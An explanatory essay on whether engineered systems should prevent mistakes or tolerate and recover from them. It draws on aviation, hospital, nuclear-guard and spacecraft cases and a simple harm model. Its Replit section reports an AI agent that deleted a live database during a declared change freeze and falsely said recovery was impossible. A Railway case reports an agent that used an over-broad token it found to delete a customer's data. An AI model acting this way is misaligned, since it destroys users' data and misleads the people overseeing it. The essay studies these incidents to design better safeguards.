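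The study compared only colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. The confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other changes could still explain the drop in detection rate, because the study was observational. Colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have had less time for each patient. The detection rate *with* AI in the second period was 25.3 percent, also below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. Hospitals have good reason to track how well doctors perform without the software, but the study does not establish that the software made them worse. Any loss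 of skill would be a latent fault that appears only when the software is unavailable or misses something.

### Replit: an agent with access to live data

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) based its account largely on Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

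When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced text about having panicked at empty query results. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything. It is easier to establish which safeguards were missing than why the agent acted as it did.

| Safeguard | In July 2025 | Replit's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Testing and live data used the same database | Separate databases |
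| Permissions | The agent could delete live records | The agent can only read live data |
| Confirmation | The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent | A planning mode without changes, and user approval before database changes go live |
| Recovery | A rollback was possible, but the agent reported that it was not | Easier restoring, and access to the documentation for the agent |

Lemkin's company lists eleven warnings in capital letters among its instructions to the agent (SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*). Like the labels on vincristine syringes, the warnings left the dangerous action possible. A database account without permission to delete would have blocked the deletion, however the agent interpreted its instructions. The recovery almost failed because Lemkin at first asked only the agent that had caused the damage about the backup.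 Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

The agent can still affect the live data indirectly. According to Replit's *Development and production*, it can change the structure of the test database, and publishing the application applies those changes to the live one. Removing a column, for example, deletes its contents. Replit flags changes that could delete data and lets users test them on a copy first, but the last safeguard is a person who reads the warning before approving the changes.

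In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of a customer of Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's own account. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task needed. Railway's website let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent sent its command through a programming interface that deleted data at once. The same command made the customer's backups appear unavailable, so one action affected both the data and the apparent means of recovering them. Railway recovered the database, then extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface (*Changelog #0288*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups. These delays protect equally well against hasty deletions by people,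 scripts and agents.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Aviation regulators have published much guidance on AI but few binding rules. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to individual areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In September 2026 EASA was still moving towards such requirements (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

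EASA's guidance distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that acts under human oversight, and AI that operates with little or no human intervention. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft, open for comment until 12 August, that covers the third category for the first time, along with systems that learn by trial and error. Under EASA's approach, a software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

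The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats models that stay fixed after training separately from models that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan and does not relax the existing limits on catastrophic failures. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing learned components in aviation. *GURU* listed it as still in development in November 2026.

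For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise an unusual object. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI, including how to choose training data and monitor the system after release. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

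Functional-safety standards for industry are the most cautious. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements, sorts AI technology by whether engineers can show its safety with existing standards, with additional methods, or not at all. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, will require manufacturers to have an outside body assess safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can change by itself.

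## When to prevent mistakes and when to tolerate them

After its agent deleted live data in July 2025, Replit took away the agent's permission to do so and also made deletions easy to undo. Engineers can rarely take every possible measure, so a small model helps to compare them.

Let $m$ be the chance of a mistake each time someone performs a task. Let $d$ be the chance that a person or machine detects the mistake, and $r$ the chance of recovering before it does harm, once someone or something has detected it. A mistake is harmless only if both detection and recovery succeed, so the chance of harm per task is

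$$\text{harm} = m(1 - dr).$$

| Case | $m$ | $d$ | $r$ | Harm per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Half as many mistakes | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Better detection and recovery | 1 in 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| No recovery possible | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| No recovery possible, half as many mistakes | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 5 |

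From this starting point, prevention and tolerance can each cut the harm roughly in half, so the cheaper one is the better choice. But if recovery is impossible, only prevention reduces the harm, even with perfect detection.

The model treats all harm as equally bad and leaves out costs and false alarms. Its most serious flaw is that it treats $m$, $d$ and $r$ as independent, when changing one often changes the others. Suppose a new design halves the number of mistakes, but operators get less practice at recovering and $r$ falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Harm then drops only from 1.9 to 1.85 per 10,000 tasks. Or suppose detection and recovery both improve to 0.95, but people feel so safe that they make twice as many mistakes. Harm then rises from 1.9 to 1.95.

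The size of such effects is hard to measure. Wiener and a colleague, Renwick Curry, argued that cockpit automation removes small mistakes but may cause large ones. In a later simulator study, Wiener's team compared crews in a traditional DC-9 with those in its more automated successor, the MD-88, and found no significant difference in how severe their mistakes were.

### The case for prevention

The value of $r$ is close to zero when harm comes too fast for anyone to step in, as with the Therac-25's first overdose in Tyler, or cannot be undone, as with a spinal injection of vincristine.

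Even when there is time, recovery often depends on people under stress. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737. The aircraft could fly on one engine, but the crew shut down the healthy right one. The vibration gauges correctly indicated the damaged engine, but such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable, and the captain disregarded them. The left engine failed on the approach, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, calls shutting down the wrong engine a relatively common mistake in twin-engine aircraft.

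Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rate redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to eliminate hazards, for example by replacing a dangerous material or simplifying the design. This is an engineering judgement, not a trial result. Their list of better methods also includes monitoring, which is part of fault tolerance, so the list supports simple designs more clearly than prevention in general.

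### The case for tolerance

Designers can prevent only the mistakes and faults they foresee. On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the industry considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The cause was volcanic ash, which nobody had considered. The aircraft glided out of the ash cloud, and the crew restarted the engines and landed safely in Jakarta. Because of incidents like this one, airlines now steer around ash clouds to prevent such failures.

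Prevention can also block the right action, as when the computers on Qantas Flight 72 briefly did not respond to the captain's attempt to stop the dive. Enforcing procedures can do the same. Leveson and colleagues note that operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances, but that ignoring procedures has also frequently caused losses. The information needed to tell these cases apart is usually available only afterwards.

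The model gives a rough test for a hard block. Let $q$ be the share of blocked actions that were right, and suppose that blocking a right action does as much harm as a mistake that nobody corrects. The block reduces harm if

$$(1-q)(1-dr) > q.$$

With $d$ and $r$ at 0.9, this holds only if fewer than about 16 percent of the blocked actions were right, because people would have corrected most of the mistakes anyway. If recovery is impossible, the limit rises to 50 percent.

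Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about which pilot errors to prevent. The Airbus A320 lets a pilot who is escaping from a sudden wind shift pull the stick all the way back, and the computer stops the nose from rising far enough to stall the aircraft. Boeing's 757 and 767 displayed the best angle and left the pilot to follow it. Wiener wrote in 1993 that only time and experience would show which approach was better.

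### Complexity and tight coupling

A different objection is that extra defences can cause accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued after Three Mile Island that accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable, in systems that combine *interactive complexity*, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, with *tight coupling*, in which one event leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. A safety device adds parts and interactions to such a system, and so creates new ways for it to fail.

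Downer illustrates the problem with an invented aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all thrust. According to Downer, Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different numbers, to argue that the 777 was safer with two engines than with four.

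The answer changes if the designers contain the explosions so that only 1 failure in 1,000 destroys the aircraft. The risk is then about 1 percent with two engines and 0.05 percent with four. Designers therefore need to combine redundancy with containment.

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but reject the idea that whole industries are bound to have them. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. Yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which he placed lower, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow acknowledged that he may have inferred how complex some systems were from how often they had accidents.

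These accident rates don't fully refute Perrow, because he thought such accidents were inevitable but rare. The stronger objection is that engineers choose much of a system's complexity and coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors with limited contact between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. These measures make the system safer by loosening its coupling, without adding redundancy.

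### When more people make a system less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. The warning applies to most jobs in which several people check the same thing, and rests on three mechanisms:

- **Common-mode failure.** An extra guard may turn out to be working for the attackers and defeat the others.
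- **Shirking.** People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. In the harm model, $d$ rises less than expected or even falls.
- **Overcompensation.** People take more risks because they feel protected, so $m$ rises.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004 because switches had been installed upside down. The psychologist Don Norman notes in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and he suspects shirking, in which people rely on others to catch mistakes. Leveson and colleagues see overcompensation, or taking more risk because there is a backup, in the decision to launch the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986. Its booster joints had two rubber seals each, and managers were confident that the second would hold if the first failed. Both failed, and the seven astronauts died.

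In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan's conclusion depends on effects that nobody has measured. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard stops an attack 75 percent of the time, and each additional guard lowers every guard's success rate by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder assumptions, in which each new guard reduces the others' performance by a fixed proportion. The table shows how often at least one guard succeeds.

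| Guards | Minus 15 points per extra guard | Minus 15 percent per extra guard | Minus 5 percent per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column is hard to believe, since it implies that six guards are useless. In the last column, shirking hardly matters. Extra guards could even improve each other's performance, because people who expect to win are more likely to stand and fight. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people for critical tasks, which protects against a traitor.

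Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't show how strong they are in practice. Bunn recommended using data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already staged. Such exercises probably understate shirking, because the guards know they are being tested. The same approach would suit other kinds of checking. A hospital could plant harmless mistakes in practice orders and compare how many one checker finds with how many two find.

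Norman adds that dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that keeps them from doing their job, for example by propping open a locked door. More training rarely solves this, because the best-trained staff do it too. The remedy is to design the safeguard to fit the way people work.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson goes further and objects to the usual picture of an accident as a chain of failures. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, most probably because its software switched off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs had sent a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them, and the software responded as its requirements stated. Because every part worked as specified, three identical computers would also have voted to switch off the engines.

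In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, there was still a fault, in the requirements. But an engineer who goes through the parts and asks how each could break may never find it. Leveson therefore proposed a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures of control. The method of analysis based on it, STPA, has four steps, shown here for the lander:

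1. Name the loss and the states that could lead to it. The loss is a crash, and one dangerous state is having the engines off above the ground.
2. Draw who or what controls each part, and what feedback they receive. The software commands the engines, and sensors in the legs report touchdown.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. Switching off the engines is dangerous before touchdown.
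4. Ask why the controller might give the dangerous command anyway. The software could register a landing too early if the sensors react to something else, such as the legs unfolding.

The lander makes the method look easy because the answer is already known. Comparisons on other systems give a more mixed picture.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA, but they needed more time. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison by Leveson's own group, in which STPA found hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially hazards involving software and people. According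 to a presentation by Kim, Japan's space agency had a similar result with an unmanned spacecraft, where STPA found everything in the agency's fault tree, as well as design flaws, software faults and dangerous interactions.

Two other comparisons were less favourable. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) analysed a car's collision-avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They counted 13 hazards that both methods found, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found. STPA gave more detailed causes, but anyone using it alone would have missed those 8.

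*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) examines the backup cooling for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. STPA identified every scenario in the plant's existing fault tree, including all 40 failure modes from its FMEA. It also gave more detail on operators' mistakes, such as connecting the pump to an empty tank because of a wrong instruction. Koivisto still saw "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The system was simple and had no automatic control, so it had little room for the software problems that STPA is meant to find.

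STPA also produces long lists without ranking them. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025) says that having no way to set priorities is a particular problem for fast-moving projects. A fault tree, by contrast, can show that one valve accounts for nearly all the risk.

All these studies count hazards or requirements, and a longer list is useful only if the additions matter. A pilot project at Google comes closer to measuring benefits. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and Google judged, though only in hindsight, that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). The evidence favours using STPA alongside the older methods where software and people interact closely. Research for the American power industry similarly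 found that no single method was enough for digital controls in nuclear plants, and Sandia National Laboratories then combined STPA with fault trees (Clark, 2019).

### How tolerance can hide decay

A system that tolerates a fault without reporting it appears to work normally while it loses its safety margin. Suppose a system has two independent channels, either of which can keep it running, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in any month. If technicians learn of every fault and repair it by the end of the month, the system fails only if both channels break in the same month. The chance of this over ten years is about 1 in 8,300. If nobody learns of the first fault, the system fails if the second channel breaks at any later time in the ten years, and the chance rises to about 1 in 78, roughly 100 times higher with the same hardware.

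In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up after leaving Perth, and the crew received a stall warning. A unit that measured the aircraft's motion contained six accelerometers. One had failed four years earlier, and the unit had stayed in service without using it. When a second failed on this flight, a software fault made the unit use the first one again. Downer writes that the designers had expected a failed accelerometer to produce zero volts, but this one produced a high voltage. The crew returned to Perth safely. Replacing the unit after the first failure would have prevented the incident.

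Automatic control can hide a problem in the same way. Wiener describes two of Norman's cases. In one, the automation compensated for a gradual loss of power in one engine of a 747, and in the other, for a serious fuel leak. Neither crew knew that anything was wrong. If the automation had reached its limit, the crew would have had to take over an aircraft in trouble without knowing why. Norman proposes that the automation keep compensating but alert the crew when it is compensating unusually hard.

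Faults need to be reported so that someone can restore the margin. Avižienis and colleagues point out that repair can count as fault tolerance if the system includes the people who do it. For most masked faults, a note to the mechanics is enough, and too many messages in the cockpit would cause problems of their own. But the crew needs to know about any fault that leaves the aircraft one failure away from danger.

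A fault report is more useful if it comes before the safety margin is gone. Wiener interviewed a Boeing 757 captain who checked the engine readings once an hour. On a flight from New York to San Francisco, the captain noticed that one engine was using too much oil and diverted to Detroit. The automatic alert would have come only when the oil fell to five quarts, perhaps over the western United States, where suitable airports are farther apart. Wiener argued that a computer could easily predict such a shortage from the trend.

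### Which tasks favour which approach

Five features of a task largely determine whether the next measure should prevent mistakes or help people recover from them.

| Feature | Favours prevention | Favours tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | Harm follows within seconds | Minutes or hours remain |
| Visibility of the mistake | The wrong action looks normal | The mistake shows up at once |
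| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action | The earlier state is easy to restore |
| Variety of situations | The same few steps every time | New situations keep arising |
| Cost of a false stop | A short delay | Stopping is itself dangerous |

Injecting vincristine into the spine is a mistake to prevent rather than tolerate according to every row of the table. The drug should never be given that way, so a bag or connector that hinders a spinal injection has very little downside.

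Mistakes in planning a flight's route can mostly be tolerated. Wiener watched a crew in Atlanta prepare to fly to Miami via TEPEE, a point near Tampa. The captain typed TEEPE, a point near Waco, Texas. The computer accepted it, but the map showed the route turning sharply west, and the crew noticed immediately. They were still on the ground and could retype the name. A block on unusual routes would have caught this mistake too, but it might also have stopped a crew from making a long detour around a storm.

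Many tasks have some features that favor preventing mistakes and others that favor tolerating them. Drug infusions are hard to reverse, but the right dose varies from patient to patient, so infusion pumps use both hard and soft limits.

The harm a false stop can do also depends on where the task is done. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because there is usually little traffic nearby, so an aircraft that climbs away is almost always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Forbidding pilots to abandon landings would be worse, since a pilot who sees danger on the runway has to be able to climb away. Leveson and colleagues recommend changing the procedures or the runways so that the escape route is clear when pilots need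 it.
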